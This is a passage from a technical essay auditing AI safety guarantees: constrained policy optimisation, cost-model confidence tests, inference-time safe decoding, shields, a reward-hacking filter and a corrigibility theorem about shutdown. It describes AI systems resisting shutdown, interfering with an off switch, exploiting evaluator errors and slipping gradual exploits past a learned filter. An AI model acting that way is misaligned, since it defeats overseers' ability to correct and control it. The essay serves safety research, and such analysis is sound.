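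where cₜ is the cost at step t. For example, a robot might earn reward for running fast and incur a cost of 1 for every step outside a safe area.

As in Safe RLHF, the constraint limits only an average, so it permits occasional runs whose cost far exceeds d. The cost function is also an evaluator, because it is a proxy for the harm designers want to prevent. It may be a formula in a simulator or a model of human judgements, while some safety methods rely instead on sensors or on an agent's own estimate of its return. The value of a guarantee depends heavily on which kind of evaluator it uses.

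### Limiting cost during training

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method meant to keep a policy near its cost limit throughout training. Each update picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ and whose estimated cost is at most d. Because nobody has run the new policy yet, the method estimates its cost by calculating how its actions would change future costs in the situations that the current policy reaches.

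The new policy will reach somewhat different situations, so its real cost can exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved that

expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all situations, from following the new policy for one step and then the current policy. It is not the evaluator's error. The table shows the possible excess over d when δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and each step costs at most 1.

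| γ | Excess allowed by the bound | Largest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 563 | 200 |

The bound is vacuous in the last two rows. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. They give no estimate of ε, but the bound keeps the excess under 10 only if ε is below about 0.002.

The proof shows where the looseness comes from:

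1. The true change in expected cost is an average over the situations that the new policy reaches, divided by 1 − γ.
2. The update averages over the current policy's situations instead. The resulting error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the distance between the two distributions of situations, measured by adding up the absolute differences in probability.
3. That distance is at most √(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ), because small differences in action can lead the two policies steadily further apart.

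For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, step 3 limits the distance between the two probability distributions to 14, but this distance can never exceed 2. Using 2 instead gives an excess of at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.99 and 40 for γ = 0.995. These bounds are no longer vacuous, but 40 is four times the largest cost limit in the experiments.

The theorem also describes an idealised update. The practical algorithm estimates costs from samples and solves a simpler approximation of the exact problem. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that it can take a bad step and break the limit, after which it makes an update purely to reduce cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the method with a bound that has the same dependence on (1 − γ)², and notes that neither bound accounts for the error of estimating costs from samples.

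The method did much better in experiments than the bound suggests. Simulated robots ran in circles within a safe area or collected apples while avoiding bombs, and their costs stayed close to the limit for most of training. A standard alternative, which gradually adjusts a penalty on cost, often overshot or overcorrected. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety buffer by including in the cost the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe area. The main evidence that the method works is therefore experimental and limited to these simulated tasks.

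The experiments also don't test the evaluator, because the cost formula was the true objective by definition. A robot outside the permitted coordinates incurred a cost of 1, and nothing else counted as harm. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, notes that the method assumes correctly specified constraints. If the cost function omits some kind of harm, the theorem places no limit on that harm.

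Singha's method gives less weight to rewards on which several value estimates or several annotators disagree. Singha's own theorem shows that training converges to a unique solution, but not that this solution is safe. The link to safety depends on a separate assumption that the reward's expected error is bounded by a function that rises with disagreement. An error shared by all the estimates and annotators would produce no disagreement, so the method would give the wrong reward full weight.

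### Confidence in a cost model's scores

For a language model, the costs usually come from another trained model. The average harm of a policy's responses then has two parts:

average true cost = average learned cost + average of (true cost − learned cost).

All three averages are over the trained policy's responses. Developers can estimate the first part as precisely as they like by scoring more responses, but this doesn't reveal the second part, which is the evaluator's error. Three recent guarantees concern only the first part.

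*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a final test to Safe RLHF. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some prompts for the test.
2. Train a policy on the others, using a stricter cost constraint than the real one.
3. Score the policy's responses to the held-out prompts with the cost model, and calculate an upper confidence limit on their average cost.
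4. Release the policy if this limit is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, report that there is no solution.

Under the theorem, the procedure has at most a δ chance of releasing a policy whose average learned cost is above the threshold, where developers choose δ. The guarantee requires prompts drawn independently from the deployment distribution, and enough of them for the average cost to be roughly normally distributed. According to the paper, new phrasings and deliberate attacks can weaken the guarantee.

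Suppose the responses to 4,000 held-out prompts have an average cost of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5. The 90% upper confidence limit on the average is −0.1, so the policy passes a threshold of 0. If the cost model underestimates the cost of these responses by 1 on average, their true average cost is 0.8 and the policy should fail. Testing more prompts would reduce the sampling error but would not correct the cost model's error.

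Testing on held-out prompts doesn't solve this problem, because the cost model that grades the test is the one the policy was trained against, and the policy may exploit its errors on new prompts too. The threshold is also uncertain, because the researchers trained the cost model without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point.

A test of the guarantee with δ = 10% produced no failures in 30 trials. By the rule of three, this limits the failure rate to about 10% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the claim if the trials were independent. But the trials used resampled versions of the same data, and the cost model defined what counted as a failure. Every candidate policy passed the final test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would catch a bad one.

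GPT-4, used as another evaluator, compared responses to 100 new prompts. It judged the high-confidence method's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. This suggests an improvement, but it doesn't show that either policy is below any particular level of harm.

### What "almost surely safe" means

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger-sounding guarantee. "Almost surely" is the mathematical term for "with probability 1". The method leaves the language model unchanged and controls how it generates each response. A cost model assigns each new token a cost of zero or more, and the method tracks how much of a fixed budget remains. A response that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty.

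The theorem states that if the best policy under this penalty has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1. Any chance of exceeding the budget, however small, would make the expected cost infinite.

Software can't use an infinite penalty, but a large one gives a similar result. Suppose the ordinary costs of a response are between 0 and 1, some policy always stays within the budget, and the penalty is 1,000. A policy that exceeds the budget with probability p has an expected cost of at least 1,000p, while the safe policy has an expected cost of at most 1. Ignoring discounting, the best policy therefore exceeds the budget at most 0.1% of the time.

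Both results assume that the method finds the best policy. In practice, it samples a limited number of continuations and uses a second trained model to predict which ones will stay within the budget. With Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget, compared with all responses from Beaver-7B, which already had safety training.

These figures come from the same cost model that the method uses to control generation. The 9% therefore shows how often the search failed according to that model, and neither figure shows how many responses were harmful. Ji and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee holds for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety measures, and defer that question to later work.

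### Calibrating the price of harm

The third method also leaves the language model unchanged. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, rank responses by

reward − λ × cost,

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. For the policy in their theory, which favours high-scoring responses but stays near the reference policy, the average cost never rises as λ increases. Developers can therefore search for the λ at which the average cost just meets the limit.

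The theorem takes the reward and cost models as given and bounds the error in λ when developers estimate it from a sample of prompts, with several responses to each. Its bound on the sampling error grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by the KL penalty's coefficient. Suppose rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, the search covers values of λ from 0 to 1, and the KL coefficient is 1. Guaranteeing λ to within 0.1 then takes at least 240 million responses to each prompt.

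The method needs far fewer in practice. Chittepu and colleagues found that best-of-N exceeded the cost limit when λ was below its calibrated value and met the limit when λ was above it. This supports the calibration, although the costs again came from a model.

They then compared λ values of 0, 0.6 (the calibrated value) and 2. A separate public cost model rated best-of-N's responses as highly harmful at λ = 0 and much less harmful at 0.6, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed.

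Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the way GPT-4o-mini rates responses. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the public models, so it may mostly be rating overall quality. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did improve as λ rose for three other generation methods, which shows that it can detect at least some reductions in harm. The public cost model comes from the group that produced the training data, so it may share errors with the model that Chittepu and colleagues trained. Human labels on a few hundred responses at each λ would help show which evaluator is right.

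### Shields and physical margins

In robotics, the evaluator's error is sometimes a measurable distance. A shield is a monitor that prevents unsafe actions. Some shields use a barrier function, a quantity that stays at or above zero while the system can still avoid an accident.

Consider a robot approaching a fixed obstacle. If its speed is v and its brakes slow it at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Let

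h = distance to the obstacle − v²/(2a).

The robot can avoid a collision as long as h is at least 0. A shield can guarantee this as follows:

1. The robot starts with h at or above 0.
2. The shield allows an action only if h will still be at or above 0 at the next decision.
3. Otherwise, the shield applies full braking. The distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance then shrink by the same amount, so h doesn't fall.

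As long as the errors never exceed their limits, the guarantee doesn't weaken however many decisions the robot makes, because each decision leaves it still able to stop.

Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and makes ten decisions a second. It covers 0.2 m before the next decision and needs 1 m to stop, so with perfect information the shield must start braking at 1.2 m. The table shows how much earlier it must brake to allow for errors.

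| Possible error | Extra distance needed |
|---|---|
| The distance sensor reads up to 0.05 m too high | 0.05 m |
| The speed sensor reads up to 0.1 m/s too low | 0.11 m |
| The brakes are up to 10% weaker than specified | 0.11 m |
| All three together | 0.29 m |

Engineers can check each row using a tape measure, a reference speed sensor and a braking test. No such instrument can measure how harmful a sentence is, so engineers can have much better evidence for a shield's margin than for a cost model's.

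The measurements still apply only to the conditions of the test. If a wet floor halves the braking, a shield that brakes at 1.49 m will let the robot hit the obstacle at about 1.2 metres per second. A distance sensor that is accurate to 0.05 m for brick may miss a glass wall and be wrong by several metres. A test of 3,000 readings that finds no errors above 0.05 m limits such errors to 0.1% of readings. At ten readings a second, that still allows 36 an hour, though most would occur when no obstacle was near.

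If the shield fails to slow the robot near glass, a policy rewarded for speed may learn to take routes along glass walls. Engineers should therefore measure the sensor's errors again on the trained robot's routes.

Other shields use a learned model to predict what will happen after an action, and block it if the predicted risk is too high. Suppose that, in every situation, the model's probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points. Over 50 steps, the predicted risk can then be wrong by up to 5 percentage points, so a shield that allows a predicted risk of 1% guarantees only that the true risk is at most 6%. Testers would also find it much harder to establish the 0.1-point limit for every situation than to check a distance sensor.

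### Filtering what an agent learns

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), the filter that the first section described briefly, controls which experiences an agent learns from. Opryshko and colleagues first train the agent on data without reward hacking. An experience consists of a situation, an action, the observed reward and the next situation. The algorithm handles each new one as follows:

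1. Compare the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold, store the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent. Train one on the stored data alone and the other on the stored data plus the new experience, with the same number of updates.
3. Run both resulting policies for n steps from the same starting situations. Add up the predicted rewards, then add the agent's learned estimate of the value that remains after step n.
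4. Store the experience if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. If not, discard it and reset the environment.
5. Update the agent and the reward model on the stored data, and continue.

If the score of each forecast policy is within ε of its true return, an accepted experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε, as the first section explained. Opryshko and colleagues also give the equivalent statement that the filter rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. The filter also never rejects an experience that would raise the true return by more than 2ε. The safety guarantee covers a single experience, and the losses from several can add up.

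### How small the MCVL margin can be

Opryshko and colleagues also show what ε depends on. If the forecasts use the true dynamics of the environment and enough runs to remove sampling error, then

ε ≤ ε_R·(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ·ε_Q.

ε_R is the reward model's largest error for any situation and action, and ε_Q is the largest error in the learned estimate of remaining value. With γ = 0.99, n = 100, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_Q = 0.5, the first term is 0.63 and the second is 0.18. The filter is then certain to reject an experience only if it lowers the true return by more than about 1.6. If the filter accepted about 60 harmful experiences that each lowered the return by slightly less than this, the total loss could be almost 100, the largest possible return if rewards run from 0 to 1.

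The next table gives this threshold, 2ε, for different forecast lengths and ε_R = 0.01.

| Steps in the forecast | ε_Q = 0.5 | ε_Q = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Longer forecasts help only if ε_Q is greater than ε_R/(1 − γ), which is 1 here. Opryshko and colleagues expect ε_Q will usually be greater, because the value estimate has not been trained on the forecast policies.

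Both errors are worst-case errors relative to the designers' intended reward. If the reward model predicts a false bonus of 50 somewhere, ε_R is at least 50 and the guarantee becomes vacuous. Opryshko and colleagues report no value for ε, although they knew the intended reward in every task and could have measured the error on at least some of the forecast policies.

The guarantee also doesn't cover experiences that skip the check in step 1. In two of the tasks, the threshold for a check was 2.0 and an episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. An exploit that added 1.9 to the reward at every step could therefore add 1,900 over an episode without triggering a check. The reward model would learn from these experiences and raise its predictions, so an exploit that grew gradually might never trigger a check.

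### Do shared errors cancel?

Opryshko and colleagues argue that the real gap is probably smaller than 2ε, because the same evaluator scores both policies from the same starting situations. Its errors should then be similar for both and largely cancel. To test this argument, write e₁ for the evaluator's error on the policy trained with the new experience, and e₀ for its error on the other policy. The filter accepts the experience when

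true return with it + e₁ ≥ true return without it + e₀,

so the loss from an accepted experience is at most e₁ − e₀.

If the evaluator overrates both policies by 3, the errors cancel and an accepted experience causes no loss, although the general bound would allow a loss of 6. But suppose that only the policy trained with the new experience visits an exploit, and the evaluator overrates that policy by 7 while scoring the other correctly. If their true returns are 4 and 10, their scores are 11 and 10, so the filter accepts the experience and the agent's true return is 6 lower than it would have been.

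The filter needs to handle this situation because its purpose is to detect experiences that would lead the agent to a new exploit. The design also makes the evaluator's errors less likely to cancel. When Opryshko and colleagues compared policies after a single update, the policies were still too similar for the filter to be reliable. Longer training makes the policies differ enough for the filter to detect a problem, but they then visit different situations, where the evaluator's errors may differ.

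### What the MCVL experiments show

The experiments covered seven tasks, four in small grid worlds and three with simulated robots. The table compares two alternatives to the filter. In the third column, the agent learned from a reward model that was fixed after initial training. The oracle is an agent trained on the true reward. The last column concerns penalties for departing from a safe policy. It gives the share of ten runs in which some penalty weight would have ranked the oracle's policy above both the safe policy and the exploiting one, across four versions of the test.

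| Task | Exploit | Frozen reward model, no filter | Runs with a workable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5 but leads the agent to move the box the wrong way | Matched the oracle | 0–60% |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut goes unpunished when no supervisor is present | Collapsed | 40–100% |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Fell short | 0–30% |
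| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay +10 instead of −1 | Matched the oracle | 0% |
| Reacher | Holding the arm in a hidden region pays +50 | Matched the oracle | Not tested |
| Ant | Hard contact with the ground at speed pays a bonus | Matched on average | Not tested |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with a low front end pays a bonus | Matched the oracle | Not tested |

Agents without either protection exploited the false rewards, while MCVL performed about as well as the oracle in all seven tasks. But the frozen reward model also succeeded in five of them, which suggests that much of the protection came from the clean initial data. The clearest evidence for the filter itself comes from Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs with the frozen model did worse than the oracle's worst run. The comparison in Tomato Watering wasn't fair, because the filter also had a model of the world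 that was unaffected by the bucket's illusion.

An invented example shows why a penalty for leaving the safe policy may have no workable weight. Suppose the observed returns are 10 for the safe policy, 14 for the oracle's policy and 30 for the exploiting policy, and their distances from the safe policy are 0, 2 and 3. The oracle's policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below 2, but it beats the exploiting one only if the weight is above 16. So even if theory guarantees that a penalty limits the damage from an inaccurate evaluator, the penalty may still prevent the best policy from being chosen. Opryshko and colleagues compared three finished policies in this test and did not train new ones with the penalty, so an intermediate policy might have done better.

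Other experiments show how much the filter depends on its evaluator. In Box Moving, the filter gave no protection without initial training, but 300 steps of training were enough in every run. In Absent Supervisor, increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only the appearance of the task, but it made the reward predictions less accurate and the filter less consistent. A previously measured margin may therefore no longer hold after even a harmless change like this.

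Opryshko and colleagues also describe a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect bonus items repeatedly instead of finishing the course. If the initial data had led the reward model to score those items highly, the filter would have accepted the exploit. The method made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Nearly all the experiments used the environment's true dynamics to make forecasts. A learned model of the dynamics worked in Box Moving, but the team did not test one in the more complex tasks.

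The filter's main limitation for safety is that it checks an experience only after the agent has acted. It can stop the agent from learning to repeat an exploit, but it can't prevent the first one. It also resets the environment after each rejection, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible after a real accident. An agent that could cause irreversible harm would need a check that runs before it acts, such as a shield.

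## Auditing a corrigibility theorem

One check on a system is a person who must approve an action before the system takes it and who can switch the system off. This protects people only if the system waits for the person's answer and doesn't interfere with the off switch. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi published a design for such a system, with proofs, in July 2025, and a revised version appeared in workshop proceedings in February 2026. The guarantees for a single decision are informative, but those for many decisions depend on conditions that no learned system is likely to meet.

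The design aims to satisfy five conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015:

1. The system shuts down when asked.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the off switch.
3. It doesn't press the switch itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any system it creates also respects shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A system that only maximises task reward has a reason to resist shutdown, since it gets no reward once it is off. A fixed penalty for resisting doesn't solve this because, as Nayebi points out, a large enough task reward outweighs it. Another approach makes the system unsure of its goal, so it treats a person's decision to switch it off as information about what people want. But *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work showing that even an aligned system may resist shutdown if it has private information.

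### Five scores and their weights

The simplest version has one round. The assistant observes part of the situation, may send the person a message, and then either acts at once (which disables the off switch), waits for approval, or shuts itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights in the table, α₁ to α₅, are invented but satisfy the paper's conditions. The task score ranges from −B to B, where B is 1 here.

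| Score | What it measures | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself off | −1 to 1 | α₁ = 2.5 |
| Switch access | Any change in the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | α₂ = 1.4 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | −1 to 1 | α₃ = 1.3 |
| Low impact | Average change in how achievable a set of other goals is | −1 to 0 | α₄ = 1.2 |
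| Task | Usefulness of the outcome | −B to B | α₅ = 0.1 |

The gaps between the weights ensure that a lapse always loses more than it can gain. The next table shows the calculation for each kind of lapse, counting any avoidable impact as the full 1.

| Lapse | Cost | Most that other scores can give back | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not waiting | 2α₁ = 5.0 | 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ = 4.0 | Δ₁ = 1.0 |
| Lying | 2α₃ = 2.6 | α₄ + 2Bα₅ = 1.4 | Δ₂ = 1.2 |
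| Avoidable impact | α₄ = 1.2 | 2Bα₅ = 0.2 | Δ₃ = 1.0 |

For example, acting without approval reduces the deference score from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 2 × 2.5 = 5. At most, it could raise the truthfulness score by 2, the impact score by 1 and the task score by 2, which would add 4 to the total.

If all three margins are positive, the policy with the highest average total always waits, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact. This holds however little the person knows and however badly they decide. The assistant can't raise its total by disobeying to earn task reward, because even the best possible task score is worth less than what it would lose by not waiting. RLHF doesn't guarantee this when it combines helpfulness and safety in one learned score.

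The total is still a single number, although Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all five conditions across a broad class of problems. Nayebi answers that the gaps between the weights let the four safety scores dominate the task score. The advantage therefore comes from capping the task reward and weighting it lightly.

A corrigible assistant can still do harm. In one of the paper's examples, the person approves everything, and the proposed action is worth −2 while shutting down is worth −1. The assistant waits for approval, gets it and takes the worse option. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi assumes that the person always switches the assistant off when the action's expected value, given what the person knows, is lower than that of shutdown. This makes the person a second evaluator, whose judgement must be error-free.

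### The abstract and the theorem assume different errors

Developers would have to learn the scores from data, so here the evaluator is the learned total. In the abstract of every version, Nayebi describes a guarantee for scores learned to a given mean squared error. The theorems instead require that, for every possible history, the learned total be within a margin of the true total, called the model error. A history records everything that happened in a round, including the situation, the message, the action and the person's reply.

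Suppose a truthfulness model misses one lie, which appears in one test history in a million. The model scores the lie 1 instead of −1, so its mean squared error is 4 in a million. But the error in the total for that history is 2 × 1.3 = 2.6, so the theorem's model error is at least 2.6.

### The bound for one round

The single-round theorem limits the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact:

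failure probability ≤ (control error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

The control error is how far the policy's average true total falls short of the best policy's. If every margin is at least 1, the control error is zero, and the model error is 0.01, then the probability is at most 0.04 × 3 = 12%. With the missed lie, the formula gives an upper bound of 29, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

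A model error of 0.01 is a strict requirement. With the weights above, it allows an error of about 0.0015 in each score if all five are wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Since the truthfulness score is always 1 or −1, a model that outputs only those two values would have to be right every time to meet the requirement.

The bound is also looser than it needs to be. The paper measures the control error on the true total, and this alone limits the failure probability:

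1. Let P be the probability that the assistant doesn't wait. Replacing each of these lapses with waiting raises the average true total by at least P × Δ₁.
2. By definition, no change of policy can raise that average by more than the control error.
3. So P is at most the control error divided by Δ₁, and the same reasoning works for lies and impact.

The model-error term is therefore unnecessary, but developers can't measure the control error because they don't know the true total. They can only look for the policy with the highest learned total. By the 2ε argument, that policy's control error is at most twice the model error, or 0.02 in the example, so its failure probability is at most 0.02 × 3 = 6%.

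This version of the argument is also closer to the abstract. It only requires the learned and true totals to agree on average, over histories from the deployed policy and from versions of it with one kind of lapse corrected. A root mean squared error of 0.01 on those histories would give the same 6%, but a low error on test cases collected before training would not be enough.

Small impacts cause a separate problem. The third margin is Δ₃ = |c_min|·α₄ − 2Bα₅, where |c_min| is the smallest nonzero impact the score can register. If |c_min| is 0.01 instead of 1, Δ₃ is at most 0.012 with these weights, even if the task's weight is set to zero. Then 1/Δ₃ is at least 83, and a model error of 0.01 makes even the tighter bound vacuous.

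The published version suggests rounding every impact up to a multiple of some fixed step, which makes the smallest penalty larger. But if the learned model estimates an impact of 0.001 where the true impact is zero, rounding turns this into an error of a whole step. That error lowers the total by more than Δ₃, so the bound is vacuous again. Another suggestion is to ignore impacts below a threshold, which tolerates small errors near zero but still leaves tiny penalties for impacts just above the threshold.

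### Why many rounds require an extreme discount

In the multi-round version, the assistant maximises the discounted sum of its totals from each round, and any system it creates inherits the same five scores. A lapse now could raise later scores, for instance by removing an obstacle to a task, so the proof requires the immediate loss from any lapse to exceed every possible later gain.

Write B_max for α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, the limit on the size of one round's total. Each later total can change by at most 2B_max, so each margin must exceed

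2·B_max·γ/(1 − γ).

With the weights above, B_max is 6.5 and the smallest margin is 1, so γ must be below 1/14. Other weights do slightly better, but a short calculation from the paper's definitions shows that γ must always be below 1/11:

1. Take a weighted average of the margins, with |c_min| at its most favourable value of 1. This gives 0.1Δ₁ + 0.3Δ₂ + 0.6Δ₃ = 0.2α₁ + 0.4α₃ + 0.2α₄ − 2Bα₅.
2. Because α₃ is less than α₂, 0.4α₃ is less than 0.2α₂ + 0.2α₃. The average is therefore less than 0.2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄), which is at most B_max/5.
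3. The smallest margin can't exceed the average, so it is below B_max/5.
4. The condition then requires 2γ/(1 − γ) < 1/5, which means γ < 1/11.

With γ = 1/11, a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1% of its value. By comparison, Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their robot experiments.

The appendix to the first version gives a limit of 1/3 instead. Nayebi gets this figure by checking that raising one weight can make each margin large enough. But raising a weight also raises B_max, which raises the threshold for the other two margins. At γ = 0.2, every margin would have to exceed half of B_max. Δ₃ can't, because it is at most α₄, the smallest of four weights that add up to at most B_max, so it is at most a quarter of B_max.

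For larger values of γ, the appendix proposes capping the rewards (reward clipping). Capping the task reward can't raise the limit above 1/11, because the calculation holds even if B is 0. Capping the total would lower B_max but could also shrink the margins, and the paper doesn't show that they would remain large enough.

### How the bound grows with the number of rounds

Even with a small enough γ, the limit on the failure probability over T rounds is a product of three factors:

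- the control error plus 4 × model error/(1 − γ), which together make up the total error;
- the sum of the inverse margins, after subtracting the threshold from each margin;
- 1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1).

For ten rounds and any γ below 1/11, the last factor is more than 2.5 billion. The second factor is more than 5/B_max, because the smallest margin is below B_max/5. To keep the failure probability below 1%, the total error must therefore be below about one trillionth of B_max.

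The actual requirement is stricter because subtracting the threshold leaves little of each margin. The weights in the next table are very close to 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so all three margins are about 1 and B_max is about 5. With γ = 0.08, the threshold is 0.87.

| Rounds | Third factor | Largest total error for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 26,500 | 0.00000002 |
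| 10 | 8.1 billion | 0.00000000000005 |

The failure limit grows in proportion to the error but exponentially with the number of rounds. A better proof couldn't remove most of this growth as long as the control error is measured on the discounted sum. With γ = 0.08, the tenth round has only about one seven-billionth of the first round's weight. A policy could therefore break the rules in every tenth round and still come within about a billionth of the best possible sum.

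One step in the first version's proof has a gap, but it is easy to repair. Nayebi first subtracts the largest possible later change in full, then treats it as multiplied by the probability of a lapse. The multiplication is correct because replacing a lapse changes later rounds only if a lapse occurred.

### Loss of control and human benefit

One of the theorem's two further parts concerns a "control meter" that rises from 0 towards 1 as people lose control. If the assistant commits no lapse in T rounds, the chance that the meter ever exceeds a level λ is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). Only values of λ up to 1 are useful, so for ten rounds this upper bound is always at least 95%.

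The other part is about whether people are better off than if they had shut the assistant down immediately. Let g be the lowest average task score in any round without a lapse. The theorem guarantees a benefit only if g is at least B, and no task score can exceed B, so g must equal B. Even then, the formula permits zero error. If g is any lower, the guaranteed benefit is negative even for a perfect evaluator.

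This happens because the proof allows shutdown to be worth as much as B in every round. If developers knew that shutdown was worth at most a smaller amount b, they could use b instead of B in that step, and any g above b would leave room for error. The single-round version compares the average task score with zero and does not have this problem. With B = 1, g = 0.5 and margins of at least 1, it guarantees a benefit if the control error plus four times the model error is at most 0.11.

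### Attackers who change the scores

None of these bounds applies if an attacker replaces the assistant's scores. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, but argues that checking a limited number of steps is practical.

In the proof in the paper's first version, the checker runs the agent repeatedly and passes it if the estimated failure rate is below 25%. But the paper defines a safe agent as one with no chance of failure within the steps being checked, and an agent that fails in 10% of runs would usually pass. By the rule of three, ruling out lower failure rates would take many more runs.

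### Moving the risk into evaluation

The paper seems to have no published reply or correction. *The Oversight Game* mentions it approvingly as a way to achieve corrigibility without making the system uncertain about people's preferences. That description fits the exact single-round result, which the problems above don't affect.

Developers could extend the single-round bound by having the assistant choose each action based only on that round's total. The task score could include an estimate of long-term value, as long as it stayed within B. The total failure probability would then grow at most linearly with the number of rounds. With margins of at least 1 and an assistant that always maximises the learned total, keeping the risk over ten rounds to 1% would require a model error of at most about 0.00017. This is still very strict for a worst-case error, but billions of times looser than the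 discounted version.

Nayebi wrote in the first version that the risk of reward hacking is "pushed into evaluation quality". This is a fair description, because the weights remove the incentive to disobey only if the learned scores are accurate. In the same version, Nayebi suggested ways to obtain the scores from current language models, such as scoring truthfulness by checking statements against retrieved facts. Nayebi also acknowledged that the truthfulness and impact measures work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, and that agents working for hours would need richer data.

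The published version no longer includes the sentence about evaluation quality. It describes learning the scores well as the natural next step and cautions that the results aren't a ready-made solution for current language models. In a talk in January 2026, Nayebi said that whether the failure probabilities are acceptable depends on the deployment. Developers would need a measured model error to calculate a failure probability for a real assistant, and the paper doesn't report any.

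## What remains if the assumption may be false

Nobody can be certain that an evaluator's error is within the margin a theorem requires. The risk from a system with a proved bound therefore also depends on how likely the error is to exceed that margin, and on what would happen if it did.

### The arithmetic of an uncertain assumption

The total probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(harm | assumption true) × P(assumption true) + P(harm | assumption false) × P(assumption false),

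where the bar means "given that". Suppose a theorem limits the probability of harm to 10⁻⁶, its assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and harm would then have a probability of 10%. The total is at most

10⁻⁶ × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%.

The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Improvement | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5001% |
| A bound a thousand times tighter (10⁻⁹) | 0.5000% |
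| Half the chance that the assumption is false | 0.2501% |
| Half the chance of harm if it is false | 0.2501% |

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this formula to scientific reports on catastrophic risks. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

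A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get. They also discuss a particle collider safety analysis that put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

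Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed probability is tiny, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher.

A safety argument can be flawed in its background theory, its model of the particular case or its calculations. Checking a proof by computer guards against mistakes in the calculations, such as the incorrect limit on γ in the corrigibility paper's appendix, but it doesn't change the chance that the evaluator's error exceeds the margin.

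### How much confidence a small risk requires

Engineers who certify software for reactors and aircraft have studied the same problem. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who believes with confidence 1 − x that a system's failure probability is at most y. If the expert can say nothing about the remaining cases, the cautious choice is to treat failure as certain in them, which gives

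y × (1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

An expert who claims a risk of 10⁻⁴ needs 99.91% confidence in that claim to conclude that the risk is at most 10⁻³. By the same calculation, an expert who claims 10⁻⁷ needs 99.99991% confidence to conclude that the risk is at most 10⁻⁶.

*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes an experiment in which 12 experts assessed a safety system. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on less than 1% of demands, yet their judgements implied an average failure probability of about 1%, because the small chance that the system was much worse accounted for most of that average.

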